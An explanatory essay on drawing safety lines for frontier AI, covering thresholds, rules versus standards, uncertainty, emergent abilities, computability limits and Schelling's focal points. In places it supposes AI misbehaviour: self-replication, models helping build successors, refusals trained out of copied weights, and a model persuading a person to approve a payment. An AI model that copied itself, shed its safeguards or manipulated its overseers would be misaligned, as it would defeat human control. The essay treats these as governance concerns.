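# Drawing safe-development lines for AI and other technologies when the risks are poorly understood

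## What is a safe-development line?

A safe-development line is a stated point beyond which the development, release or use of a technology must stop or meet extra conditions. Governments have long drawn such lines for aircraft, nuclear plants and medicines. More recently, governments and companies have drawn them for artificial intelligence (AI), mainly for the most capable general-purpose systems, known as frontier AI. Many lines are conditional, so a developer who reaches one may continue once certain safeguards are in place. A red line is stricter because nobody may cross it, whatever the benefit. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, a post on the AI policy website of the OECD (an organisation of mostly wealthy countries), defines red lines as non-negotiable prohibitions on uses and behaviours that are too dangerous or unethical to permit.

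A safe-development line is a limit that people set, and it can differ from the point at which danger begins. A speed limit of 100 km/h is a line, but the speed at which a car slides off a bend depends on physical conditions. On a flat bend, tyres lose their grip at roughly v = √(μgr), where r is the radius of the bend, g is the acceleration due to gravity and μ measures how well the tyres grip the road. If the radius is 150 metres, a car slides at a little over 120 km/h on dry asphalt, where μ is about 0.8. In heavy rain μ may fall to 0.4, and the car slides at about 87 km/h, although the speed limit is still 100 km/h.

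A road engineer can work out the danger point and then set one limit for every driver. For AI, the danger point is where the technology becomes able to cause catastrophe, and nobody knows how to calculate it. People who draw lines for AI therefore rely on a proxy, a quantity they can measure in place of the danger. Much of the disagreement about these lines is about which proxy to use.

### What lines refer to

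Some lines restrict how a technology is used. The European Union's ban on "nudification" apps, which make sexual images of real people without their consent, began to apply on 2 December 2026 (European Commission, *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying*, 2026). Other lines restrict what the system itself does. The World Economic Forum's *AI red lines*, by a group of its advisers including the computer scientist Stuart Russell, lists "no self-replication" as a possible red line, meaning that an AI system must not copy itself on its own initiative.

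Limits on use and limits on behaviour can look alike because both may address the same harm, such as surveillance. A limit on how the police may use AI video analysis restricts the police but leaves the software as capable as before. A behavioural line restricts how the system is designed. In the World Economic Forum's example, an AI agent must not spy on people through webcams, even when spying would help it with a legitimate request. Governments usually enforce limits on human conduct by punishing violations, whereas a behavioural line can also require engineers to build the limit in before release.

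A capability threshold is a line based on what a model can do, such as help a novice make a biological weapon. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) describes how the AI company Anthropic adopted a policy in 2023 that ties particular capabilities to particular safety measures. A risk threshold is a limit on the probability of a given amount of harm. The paper gives an example from American aviation, where the probability of failures that would prevent a safe landing must not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. A compute threshold is based on the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The EU's AI Act sets one at 10^25, above which the model's provider has stricter duties.

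Koessler and colleagues rank these three by how closely each relates to the harm. Training compute is easy to count, and a developer can forecast it before training starts, but it is a very imperfect guide to danger. Capabilities are a better guide but harder to test. Risk estimates address the harm directly, but for AI they are still highly unreliable. Choosing where to draw a line therefore involves a tradeoff between relevance to the harm and ease of measurement.

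The last kind of line limits the rate of progress. In November 2026 Anthropic announced that it would wait 14 days before using a new advanced model to help build its successors, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving itself* (2026). The wait is meant to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI models help to build better models, which then build even better ones. Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, had recommended 60 to 90 days. Both waiting periods are safe-development lines, though neither is based on a measured point at which progress becomes dangerous.

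### How developers build a large AI model

A model passes through several stages and can cross a line at any of them, but capability and compute thresholds refer to it as if it were one finished object.

A large language model begins as a neural network, a mathematical function with billions or more adjustable numbers called parameters or weights. These numbers start out random, so the output is gibberish. In *pretraining*, the developer runs an enormous amount of text through the network. At each step the network assigns probabilities to the next fragment of text, and the training program slightly adjusts the parameters to make the actual fragment more probable. After trillions of fragments, the network has learned grammar, facts, programming languages and a good deal of chemistry and biology, because all of these help to predict text. The resulting model continues whatever text a person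 gives it but does not yet behave like an assistant.

*Later training* changes that. Developers train the network further on examples of good answers and on people's ratings of its answers. They also use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task many times and the training program strengthens whatever led to success. The task is often a mathematical or programming problem whose answer a computer can check. At this stage a model learns to follow instructions, refuse some requests and work through long problems. The same methods can remove refusals, so someone with a copy of the weights can undo part of the developer's work.

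Finally, developers and customers put *tools* around the model. They may connect it to a search engine, let it run programs, give it a store of notes as memory, or set many copies to work together. None of this changes the weights, but it may greatly change what the system can do. A model that only produces text can describe how to break into a computer, while one connected to a command line and the internet may be able to do it.

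A compute threshold therefore counts the training stages but not the tools. A capability test can also miss some of what a system can do if the testers use a simpler set-up than customers later build. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) notes that the capabilities of frontier systems depend on context, prompting (how a user words the request), tools and interaction with other systems. A developer may honestly report in March that a model fell short of a threshold, yet the same weights may exceed it in June in a customer's set-up.

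### Rules and standards

Whoever draws a line also has to decide when to settle what it requires. Lawyers call the line a *rule* if lawmakers settle this beforehand, as with a speed limit of 100 km/h. They call it a *standard* if the law gives only a general requirement, such as reasonable care, and a judge decides afterwards what that required of a particular driver, given the road and the weather.

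The American legal scholar Louis Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, compared the costs of the two. A rule usually costs more to create, because somebody must study the problem and fix the answer before anyone acts. A standard tends to cost more each time people use it, because drivers must guess what a court will think and the court must then examine the facts afresh. Which is cheaper overall therefore depends heavily on how often the question comes up. Suppose a rule costs R to write and r to apply on each occasion, while a standard costs S to write and s to apply. The rule is cheaper overall once the number of occasions exceeds (R − S)/(s − r). For example, using invented figures, a rule that costs an extra $1 million to write and saves $500 on each occasion pays for itself after 2,000 occasions.

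Traffic on a busy road passes that number within hours, but few companies build frontier AI models, and each new model differs from the one before. On cost alone, that favours standards. But Kaplow also gives a reason to prefer rules. When people can easily find out what a rule requires, they are more likely to act on it than on a standard whose content is settled only after they have acted. Where a single mistake could be catastrophic, guidance beforehand is worth much more than an accurate verdict later.

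Kaplow also separates this choice from how simple a law should be. A law can be elaborate and still be a rule. For example, French motorways have a limit of 130 km/h in dry weather and 110 in rain, which follows the danger point more closely than a single limit would.

In practice, safe-development lines often combine rules and standards. The European ban on nudification has elements of both. It covers realistic intimate or sexually explicit material of an identifiable person who has not explicitly consented, and the maximum fine is €35 million or 7 per cent of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*). But *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* (Kitson, 2026) reports that a system that could be misused in this way may still be sold if it has "adequate technical safeguards", which is a standard because somebody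 must judge what is adequate. Anthropic's waiting period also combines the two. The wait is fixed at fourteen days, but it applies only after training a model that "advances the frontier", according to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026). Because the scheme is voluntary, the company itself judges whether a model does so.

One way to handle the vagueness is to draw two boundaries, one below which conduct is clearly acceptable and one above which it is clearly unacceptable, and then study cases to narrow the grey area between them. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks* recommends this for AI, and British nuclear regulation already does something similar. Koessler and colleagues report that British regulation treats a risk of death to a member of the public as unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year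 and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. Between those limits, the operator must make the risk as low as is reasonably practicable, which is again a standard.

How far the grey area can shrink depends on the subject. Self-replication involves identifiable events that a tester can look for. "Power-seeking" is much harder to identify, since a system that requests more computing time for a harmless task is, in a sense, gaining power. Advice on weapons of mass destruction is also hard to judge because, as the World Economic Forum's advisers point out, its effectiveness depends on what the person asking already knows and intends.

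### Risk, uncertainty and ignorance

The British nuclear figures depend on someone being able to estimate the odds. The economist Frank Knight (1921), in *Risk, Uncertainty and Profit*, used the word *risk* only for that situation. He used true *uncertainty* to mean that several outcomes are possible and nobody can measure their probabilities. A business that knows the odds cannot foresee any single loss, but it can predict its total losses over a large number of ventures and budget for them. Under uncertainty, it has no such estimate to use in its budget.

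*Ignorance* goes further than uncertainty because nobody has thought of some of the possible outcomes. An engineer with 30 years of rainfall records for the bend faces risk. An engineer on a new road in an unfamiliar climate faces uncertainty, because he knows that rain makes tyres slip but not how often it will rain. An engineer who had never heard of black ice would be in a state of ignorance.

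People drawing a line have less to work from under uncertainty than under risk, and less still under ignorance. Under risk, they can decide how much harm is tolerable and calculate where the line should go. Aviation can use a probability as small as one in a billion because engineers have long records of how often parts fail and can combine the failure rates of separate parts. Under uncertainty, people have to judge where the line should go, and competent people will disagree. Under ignorance, a line that is needed may not be drawn at all, because nobody has thought of what it should forbid.

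AI involves risk, uncertainty and ignorance. A company can measure how often its model gives a forbidden answer to a fixed set of test questions, which is ordinary risk. The chance that terrorists succeed because of such an answer is uncertain. Ziosi and colleagues report that methods for anticipating misuse of frontier systems remain immature and that most organisations do not list misuse scenarios systematically, so they may be ignorant of some kinds of misuse because they have not looked for them. Policy writers use *deep uncertainty* to describe situations in which people cannot agree on the possible outcomes or their probabilities.

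### The two errors

A line in the wrong place can forbid something safe or allow something dangerous. The 100 km/h limit does both on the same bend. It forbids a safe 115 km/h on a dry day and allows a dangerous 95 in a downpour. Lowering the limit would allow fewer dangerous speeds but forbid more safe ones. Reducing both errors requires better knowledge of the danger point, or a line that follows it more closely, as the French limit does.

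The two errors are rarely equally harmful. One delays the driver on the dry road by a few seconds, while the other could kill the driver in the rain. Let p be the probability that an activity is dangerous, L the loss if it is dangerous and people go ahead, and B the benefit they give up if it is safe and they ban it. A ban has the lower expected loss when pL > (1 − p)B, or equivalently when p > B/(B + L). If L is 99 times B, any probability of danger above 1 per cent is enough to justify the ban.

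L can be so much larger than B mainly because some losses are permanent. A parliament can lift a mistaken ban the following year, but it cannot reverse a catastrophe. Fines and prison may deter ordinary harms, but they are of little use against an event after which people no longer control the systems in question.

Still, forbidding something safe can do serious or lasting harm. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, recalls that his father died of a disease that became curable only a few years later. A ban that delays such cures does permanent harm to the patients who die waiting. Amodei adds that a country which declines to build AI may leave it to authoritarian powers. If he is right, a ban in one country would not remove the danger, and the sum above would overstate what the ban achieves. The sum also depends on p, which has no agreed value under uncertainty, so two people who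 agree on how bad each error would be can still reach opposite conclusions about a ban.

The errors also differ in how easy they are to notice. A dangerous product that reaches the market has visible victims, and an inquiry usually follows. If a ban prevents a useful drug from being developed, the patients the drug would have saved never learn that it could have existed.

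## Why might nobody be able to say in advance what is safe?

Better knowledge of the danger point would reduce both errors. There are at least six reasons to doubt that anyone can get that knowledge in time. Some apply to any new technology and some only to software, and they vary considerably in strength.

### Too early to know, too late to change

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), the British scholar David Collingridge described what is now called the Collingridge dilemma. While a technology is young, people can change it easily but know too little about its harms to justify doing so. By the time the harms are apparent, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, 2018). Part of the difficulty is political. Control requires legal authority and political support, among other things, according to *Social Control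 of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review. An established industry can make both hard to obtain.

Leaded petrol is an example of a technology whose accepted safety limit was wrong for decades. American companies began selling it in 1923, and critics soon warned that it might poison people. But the leading authority on lead in the 1930s was Robert Kehoe, whose laboratory the industry funded, and his findings became the basis for the exposure limit, which Genus and Stirling call erroneous. Carmakers meanwhile designed engines around the fuel. Algeria, the last country to sell it for cars, stopped in 2021.

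Collingridge still thought control was possible. He argued that people should choose technologies whose mistakes they can correct, rather than try to foresee everything. That means keeping several options open, preferring low fixed costs, and building many small units instead of a few large ones. He studied tower blocks, nuclear power, irrigation schemes and the space shuttle, and listed long lead times, large units, heavy investment and specialised infrastructure as features that make mistakes expensive to fix when they are discovered late. He also thought that experience with similar decisions could help people avoid the worst mistakes, even when they know little about the new technology.

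Frontier AI has some of these features, since it depends on enormous data centres full of specialised chips. But a company can withdraw a model within hours if it runs the model on its own computers, whereas it cannot get the weights back once it has published them. Developers can therefore choose, to some extent, how severe the dilemma will be. The dilemma is a good argument against fixing a permanent line at the outset, but a much weaker one against a provisional line that people revise as they learn. Collingridge's remedy of learning from mistakes works only if the early mistakes are small enough to survive, and nobody can promise that for a technology that might cause a catastrophe.

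### Dangers nobody has imagined

A list of forbidden capabilities contains only dangers that somebody has thought of. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn, with no way to put one back. White balls are beneficial inventions, grey ones do some harm, and a black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Nobody has drawn a black ball so far, which Bostrom attributes to luck rather than careful policy.

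When the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, nobody knew how hard it would be to build a bomb. It turned out to take several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are difficult and expensive to make. Bostrom asks what would have happened if glass, metal and a battery had been enough. Any capable science student could then have destroyed a city, and to prevent this, a government would have had to close physics departments or confiscate window panes. A committee setting safety limits in 1932 would not have known to consider either kind of bomb.

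Calculations can rule out only the dangers that people think to check. In 1942 Edward Teller, one of the scientists on the American bomb project, worried that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere. His colleagues correctly calculated that it would not. Before the Castle Bravo test of 1954, American scientists predicted a yield of 6 megatons, with a range of 4 to 8. The bomb yielded 15, and fallout poisoned islanders and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. The scientists had assumed that lithium-7, one of the two forms of lithium in the bomb, would not contribute to the reaction, so their range allowed only for errors in the processes they had considered.

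In 1962 engineers working on the American Minuteman missile devised a more systematic method, the fault tree, which nuclear engineers later adopted. They start from a disaster, such as damage to the reactor core, and work back through the combinations of failures that could cause it. If cooling stops only when two pumps fail, and each independently has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing, the chance of losing both is 1 in a million. But if a flood can stop both pumps and the engineers left it off the tree, the true chance may be far higher. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, point out that the method assumes engineers can identify beforehand how a system might fail. They think the method works well for reactors and aircraft, but not for general-purpose AI systems, which lack such clear boundaries.

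Unknown dangers often come with clues. Bostrom amends his urn so that the balls have different textures, which hint at a ball's colour before anyone draws it. A physicist in 1933 could have suspected, without a design for a bomb, that an enormous new source of energy could be used as one. People can also search more methodically. Jackson and colleagues describe a method that starts from broad categories, such as what a system can do, what it knows, what it can access and which parts of society it could affect, and then examines how these combine. This should find dangers that a list of familiar scenarios would miss, although people still have to think of the categories.

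Another reply is that the urn also contains antidotes. *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes this case for faster invention. A reader objected in the comments that an antidote must be deployed as well as discovered, since someone needs to release an engineered virus only once, while the vaccine has to reach people everywhere. The essayist answered that an antidote must also be cheap enough, so a virus costing $5 per infection might call for a vaccine costing $1 per dose. Cost matters, but the reader's objection still stands because a cheap vaccine can arrive too late.

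Nobody can show that a list of dangers is complete. This is true of every invention, including bicycles, so it can't by itself justify restricting some inventions and not others. Bostrom considers the risk of accidental devastation negligible for most inventions, but potentially significant for those that create conditions without precedent. The argument for restriction is therefore strongest where past experience is least relevant, which makes it stronger for highly capable AI than for a new type of bicycle.

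### The same skill in different hands

Suppose a model can find a serious flaw in a widely used program overnight. The program's users are safer if its maker runs the model first and repairs the flaw, but a criminal who runs it first can use the flaw to break in.

The danger depends on the defenders as much as on the user. In an invented example, criminals need five days to turn a published flaw into a working attack. A bank that installs fixes within two days is protected, while a hospital that takes 60 days is exposed for 55 days. If the hospital automates its updates the following year, the danger falls even though the model hasn't changed. For similar reasons, Jackson and colleagues want to assess the whole AI system, including its tools and interfaces, instead of the model alone. A capability threshold that refers only to the model leaves out much of what determines the harm.

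A tester does not need to foresee every setting, though. It may be enough to assume a bad one, with a skilled criminal, good tools and slow defenders, and ask what the model could do there. A company that keeps control of the weights can also determine part of the setting by deciding who uses the model and with which tools.

For some skills, the setting makes little difference. Bostrom compares two imaginary inventions, each of which takes five semi-skilled people a year to use. One produces a bulky nuclear device of a few kilotons, and he thinks the great majority of cities might escape destruction if this invention existed. The other produces a biological agent that can kill billions from a single release. Only the biological agent clearly threatens civilisation, and it would be unacceptable no matter who had it or how quickly hospitals responded.

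A line based on capability alone is therefore easier to justify for making pandemic pathogens than for finding software flaws. A line strict enough to stop every criminal from finding flaws would also stop the people who repair them. For skills like this, a useful line has to specify the users and safeguards as well as the model, and somebody has to revise it when defences change.

### Do abilities appear suddenly?

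Developers may not know even roughly what their next model will be able to do. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) defines an ability as *emergent* if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extending the trend from the smaller ones. On a test of arithmetic with two- and three-digit numbers, OpenAI's GPT-3 models scored close to zero until training reached about 2 × 10^22 operations, and then improved sharply. The amount of computation at which this skill appeared also differed between model families, as Google's LaMDA models improved sharply only at about 10^23 operations.

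Experts can also misjudge why a model fails. In one test, a model must decide whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. The largest GPT-3 model did no better than guessing, and its developers suggested that the design or the training method might be the cause. Google later trained a model called PaLM with about eight times as much computing power and without the changes GPT-3's developers had proposed, and it scored well above chance.

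In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied that the jumps come from the way researchers score the answers. Suppose an answer has ten independent parts, the model gets each part right with probability p, and the scorer accepts only a perfect answer. The chance of success is then p^10. As p rises steadily from 0.5 to 0.7 to 0.9, the success rate goes from 0.1 per cent to 3 per cent to 35 per cent, so the score seems to leap even though the skill improves smoothly. The leap disappears if the scorer gives credit for each correct part.

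Wei and colleagues had already found that on six of their tasks, the models assigned steadily higher probabilities to the right answers while their scores stayed flat. But they also found jumps on multiple-choice questions, which don't require a long, perfect answer. Later evidence contradicts the stronger claim Schaeffer made to Stanford HAI, in *AI's Ostensible Emergent Abilities Are a Mirage*, that the mirage exists "only" because of the choice of metric. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) used two large sets of exam questions to test models at intermediate stages of training. The improvement was still sharp when the paper replaced right-or-wrong scoring with the probability that each model gave to the correct answer.

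*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (Zhao, Qin and colleagues, 2025) compared training runs that differed only in their random seeds, the arbitrary numbers that set such things as the network's starting state. On some tasks, the runs split into a group that succeeded and a group that failed, and larger models were more likely to succeed. Suppose 10 per cent of runs succeed at one size and 90 per cent at the next. A laboratory that trains one model of each size will probably see a failure followed by a success, and will mistake a gradual rise in the odds for a sudden jump in ability.

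*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) followed this up by training small models of five sizes, ten times each. Abilities appeared abruptly, at unpredictable moments, when a network learned which earlier words to draw on for a particular task. The largest model had 410 million parameters, about 400 times fewer than GPT-3, so the finding may not carry over to frontier models. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, also describes two models that predicted text equally well but differed dramatically in what they could do. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (November 2026) concludes that the choice of metric explains some reported jumps but not all of them. Researchers still do not know which jumps in behaviour reflect a real change in a model's internal workings.

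Schaeffer and colleagues' explanation is only partly reassuring for drawing lines. Making a weapon resembles the ten-part answer, because getting nine of ten steps right may produce nothing. Smooth improvement in each step can therefore lead to a sudden improvement in what a criminal achieves. Developers can use this work to anticipate the jump by measuring the steps separately and extending the trend. Zhao and colleagues add another possible warning sign, since on their tasks a few lucky training runs could succeed at model sizes well below those at which most runs did. But nobody trains a frontier model ten times to see how often an ability appears. A line based on size or computing power will sometimes miss an ability, so developers have to test each finished model for it, and those tests can fail too.

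### What computer science has proved

A mathematical argument seems to show that nobody can say in advance what is safe. In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no procedure can determine, for every program and every input, whether the program will eventually stop. Henry Gordon Rice extended the result in 1953. His theorem covers any property that some programs have and others lack, provided it depends only on what a program computes and not on how its code is written. No procedure can correctly decide, for every program, whether it has such a property.

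*Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca et al., 2021) applied this reasoning to dangerous AI. Suppose there were a perfect safety checker, which always finished and correctly determined whether a program would harm people. For any program P, someone could write a new program that runs P in isolation and then, if P stops, harms people. The new program is harmful exactly when P stops, so running the checker on it would show whether P stops. Turing proved that no procedure can determine this for every P, so the perfect checker cannot exist.

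The proof is sound but narrower than the paper's title might suggest. It shows that no single procedure can give the right answer for every possible program, but people may still be able to prove that a particular program is safe. In 2009 an Australian research group completed a proof that seL4, an operating system core of about 8,700 lines of code, does what its specification requires. Rice's theorem did not prevent this because the group had to deal with only one program, which it had written with the proof in mind.

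An imperfect checker can also be useful if it can return "don't know" as well as "safe" or "unsafe". A regulator could approve only the programs the checker proves safe. This would reject some safe programs, but when a catastrophe is possible, that is less harmful than approving an unsafe one.

Strictly speaking, the theorems do not apply to real computers, because they concern machines with unlimited memory. A machine with fixed memory has a finite number of states, so in principle somebody could check them all. But this is impractical, because just 300 bits of memory have more possible states than there are atoms in the observable universe.

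Proving that a large AI model will not harm people would require defining harm in mathematical terms and describing the part of the world in which the model acts. The seL4 group had a precise specification, but nobody has anything comparable for a chatbot that advises millions of people. This is a serious obstacle, and it arises well before the theorem becomes relevant. It exists because people do not know how to write such a specification, and Turing's proof has no bearing on whether they will learn. The mathematical argument is therefore a very weak objection to safety lines. Regulators need a verdict only on the system that a company wants to build or release, not on all possible programs.

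### Precise lines drift from the danger

The final argument concerns the wording of the line. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) invited 182 researchers to discuss AI systems that do AI research, and interviewed 25 of them in August and September 2025. They found seven of the 25 through a literature search, eight through conference workshops, and ten through professional contacts and recommendations from earlier interviewees. Seven worked at frontier AI companies and four had done so before. Nine were academics, and the rest worked elsewhere in industry or for nonprofits.

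The interviewers defined a red line as a limit that, if crossed, should trigger a big response from developers or governments. A red line in this sense is looser than an absolute prohibition. The researchers disagreed about whether such lines were a good idea, and even supporters saw three obstacles.

One difficulty was specifying the line. As a forecasting researcher put it, "The more concrete your red line, the more decoupled it becomes" from the danger. Several international scientists' statements have called for a ban on AI that improves itself without human approval. That wording expresses the worry well, but an interviewee pointed out that it might cover even ordinary programming tools that make code run faster. A tester could check a more definite ban, such as one on AI systems that train a model of 7 billion parameters by themselves. But one system might do that harmlessly, and another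 might speed up research dangerously without doing it.

Another obstacle was enforcement. A researcher at a frontier company thought verifying compliance would be "a nightmare", and some interviewees feared that enforcement would require authoritarian control or unjustifiable surveillance. The remaining obstacle, raised by people who build the technology, was again Collingridge's dilemma about timing, since a line could block useful work if drawn too early and would be useless if drawn too late.

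In the interviews, researchers suggested milestones that would show AI research becoming automated, including top performance on International Mathematical Olympiad problems. Field's follow-up, *What to Do When AI Builds Its Own Successor* (2026), reports that AI systems have since passed some of these milestones, but it still leaves open how close the world is to recursive self-improvement. Anyone who had made the Olympiad a red line would have had to respond to an event that left the original worry unresolved.

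But a line can become somewhat inaccurate and still be useful. Setting it well short of the suspected danger leaves room for error, and reviewing it every few months gives the error less time to grow. People can also combine a precise trigger with a general requirement, so that crossing the trigger leads to an inquiry instead of an automatic ban. Crude, fixed lines are also harder to argue around than flexible ones, and a former researcher at a frontier company called red lines "the dumbest possible supervisor but the most trustworthy". The interviews make a good case against leaving a precise line unchanged for years, but they don't make a good case against having a precise line.

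The researchers agreed much more widely on transparency measures, such as requiring companies to report how far they have automated their own research. Field and colleagues write that almost all of them favoured such measures, and in his follow-up Field describes them as unanimous that the government and the public should know more about AI developments. Only five clearly preferred transparency to fixed thresholds, so the wide support for transparency does not mean that most wanted to give up fixed thresholds. The sample was also small and not random, and the first author alone developed the categories for analysing the interviews. Transparency is easier to agree on partly because it postpones the decision about whether to stop a company, which a government still has to make when it receives a worrying report.

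### Which kind of impossibility?

Only the argument from Turing and Rice proves a general impossibility, which is that no single procedure can correctly judge the safety of every possible program. The urn argument shows that nobody can be certain of having thought of every danger. That is a reason for caution, but it doesn't prove that judgement is impossible, since people approve medicines and aircraft without that certainty.

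It might instead mean that today's knowledge is not enough to say in advance what is safe. The arguments support this reading for the most capable general-purpose AI. Developers cannot reliably predict which abilities a larger model will have, which abilities customers' tools will add, or how closely a chosen milestone will match the danger. *When AI Builds AI*, by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, finds that existing measurements are not good enough to forecast automated AI research, and that extreme scenarios may be hard to detect or rule out in advance. It also predicts that collecting better indicators would give a significantly clearer picture. This kind of ignorance can therefore be reduced, although Collingridge's dilemma suggests that some of it will return with each new technology.

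Under either meaning, it may still be possible to judge safety in advance in narrow cases. A hospital can set sensible limits for a program that only reads X-rays, has no internet connection and leaves the diagnosis to a doctor, because the main ways it can do harm are familiar and the hospital can count its mistakes. Even with a general-purpose model, engineers may be able to prove some things about the surrounding software, such as that no payment leaves an account until a person presses a button. That proof would not rule out the model persuading the person to press it.

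## Is a line worth drawing when its place is a guess?

If nobody knows at what point a general-purpose AI model becomes dangerous, any line drawn for it is partly a guess. The best case for drawing one anyway comes from the American economist Thomas Schelling, who studied how rivals come to respect limits. He argued that a limit holds when each side expects the other to stop there. That expectation depends mostly on how easily both sides can recognise the limit, and much less on whether it is in the ideal place.

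### Why an arbitrary limit can hold

In *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling (1980) describes a game in which two players who cannot communicate each choose heads or tails. If both choose heads, player A gets $3 and player B gets $2. If both choose tails, the prizes are reversed, and if they choose differently, neither gets anything. When Schelling tried the game on a small group of people, 16 of the 22 who played as A chose heads, and so did 15 of the 22 who played as B, although tails offered B the larger prize.

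In another game, two commanders each draw a line on a map to show how far their troops will advance. The troops fight if the lines overlap or leave a gap. Most players on both sides drew their line exactly along the river on the map. The 15 who ignored the river drew 14 different lines.

Schelling called an obvious meeting place like the river a *focal point*. It has to be conspicuous, and it helps if it is unique. The map also had several roads, so a player who thought of using one could not tell which the other would pick. A focal point does not have to be fair, and the river may well give one commander the better land.

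Focal points still matter when rivals can talk. In most negotiations, both sides would accept a range of outcomes rather than have no deal, so each can hope that the other will concede a little more. Schelling defends an arbitrary stopping place by asking, "If not here, where?" Someone who has demanded 60 per cent can retreat to 50 and plausibly stop there, but if he retreats to 49, the other side will expect him to keep conceding.

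His wartime example is poison gas, which the main armies in Europe did not use on the battlefield in the Second World War. A rule of "no gas" avoided the questions that "some gas" would have raised about how much, where and against whom, which enemies had no way to settle.

In his Nobel lecture, *An Astonishing Sixty Years*, Schelling (2005) applied the same reasoning to nuclear weapons. By about 1960, American engineers could build nuclear bombs less powerful than the largest conventional ones, so the line between the two kinds no longer matched the damage they did. The line held anyway, even though powerful people had tried to remove it. In 1953 John Foster Dulles, the American secretary of state, called the distinction false and wanted to break it down. In 1964 President Lyndon Johnson said there was no such thing as a conventional nuclear weapon, and pointed out that no country had used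 a nuclear weapon for 19 years. By then, those years of restraint had become a reason not to cross the line.

The line also ruled out projects that might have been harmless. In the 1970s some engineers proposed exploding tiny thermonuclear bombs in underground caverns to make steam for clean electricity. Schelling recalls that experts on arms control and energy dismissed the idea without argument. They objected similarly to using nuclear explosions to dig canals and harbours, because this would accustom the world to nuclear explosions. Every exception would have made the line less clear. Supporters of a bright line therefore knowingly accept one of the two errors, forbidding some things that are safe.

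The nuclear record is impressive, but it is a single case, and Schelling acknowledged that luck may have played a part. He did not know whether the tradition would have survived being broken once. Nuclear attacks are also impossible to hide, whereas a company can secretly train a model with a forbidden capability.

Schelling also described how to spoil a focal point. When his players had to share a tax bill and knew only each other's incomes, most divided it in proportion to income. When he added details about family size and spending habits, most split it evenly instead. He suggested that a negotiator who dislikes the obvious outcome can obscure it by finding several definitions for every term. Negotiators could easily do this with AI, since people already disagree about what counts as self-improvement or autonomy.

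### Experiments with a hidden threshold

Schelling's players gain only if their choices fit together. But when people share a danger, each would often like the others to make the sacrifices needed to avoid it. Barrett and Dannenberg (2012) studied this in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* with 400 students at the University of Magdeburg in Germany, who played a game in groups of ten. The two economists had climate change in mind but did not tell the students.

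Each student started with €31 and could spend up to €11 of it on poker chips for the group. A student's first ten chips cost €0.10 each and the next ten cost €1 each. Each chip bought paid every one of the ten players €0.05. If the group's total number of chips fell below a threshold, every player lost €15. Before buying chips, each player proposed a target for the group and pledged an amount of their own, but neither was binding.

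Ten groups knew that the threshold was 150 chips. A fair share was 15 chips, which cost €6. Each player went home with €32.50 if everybody bought a fair share, and with €16 if nobody bought any chips. A player who expected the other nine to buy 135 chips had a selfish reason to buy the last 15, since holding back would save €6 but cost more than €15. Eight of the ten groups avoided the catastrophe. In each of the two that failed, one person had bought far fewer chips than he or she had pledged. Ten more groups knew the threshold but were told only that the loss would be between €10 and €20, and all ten avoided the loss.

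Other groups knew only that the threshold lay between 100 and 200, with every number equally likely. A computerised spinning wheel chose the number after the groups had bought their chips. All ten of these groups suffered the catastrophe. On average, members proposed a group target of 166 chips, and each group pledged 158 and bought 77. Another ten groups, for whom both the threshold and the loss were uncertain, did no better.

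Once a group has 100 chips, each extra chip lowers the chance of catastrophe by one percentage point, which is worth €0.15 to its buyer (one per cent of €15). The chip also pays the buyer €0.05, so the buyer gets €0.20 for a chip that costs €1. The ten players together get €2. The group would therefore do best to buy all 200 chips, but each player does better by leaving the expensive ones to the others.

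The same arithmetic shows how much uncertainty a group can tolerate. If the threshold could lie anywhere in a range R chips wide, an extra chip within that range lowers the chance of catastrophe by 1/R, which is worth €15/R to the buyer. Buying is worthwhile if 15/R + 0.05 is at least 1, which means R can be no more than about 15.8. Barrett and Dannenberg (2014) tested this prediction in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*. When the threshold lay between 145 and 155, a range of 10, four of ten groups bought enough chips to be certain of safety, and the other six had at least a 30 per cent chance of it. When it lay between 140 and 160, a range of 20, every group failed.

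Later experiments gave less extreme results. Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025), in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, had groups of six play over ten rounds, so players could see what the others had paid. On average, groups had a 90 per cent chance of avoiding catastrophe when they knew the threshold was $120, and a 42 per cent chance when it could be anything from $0 to $240. Some groups learned halfway through that it lay between $108 and $132, and their chance was 61 per cent. With only ten groups in each condition, the rise from 42 to 61 could be luck. Most of the groups that got this warning aimed for about $120, which left a 50 per cent risk, although another $2 from each player would have removed it.

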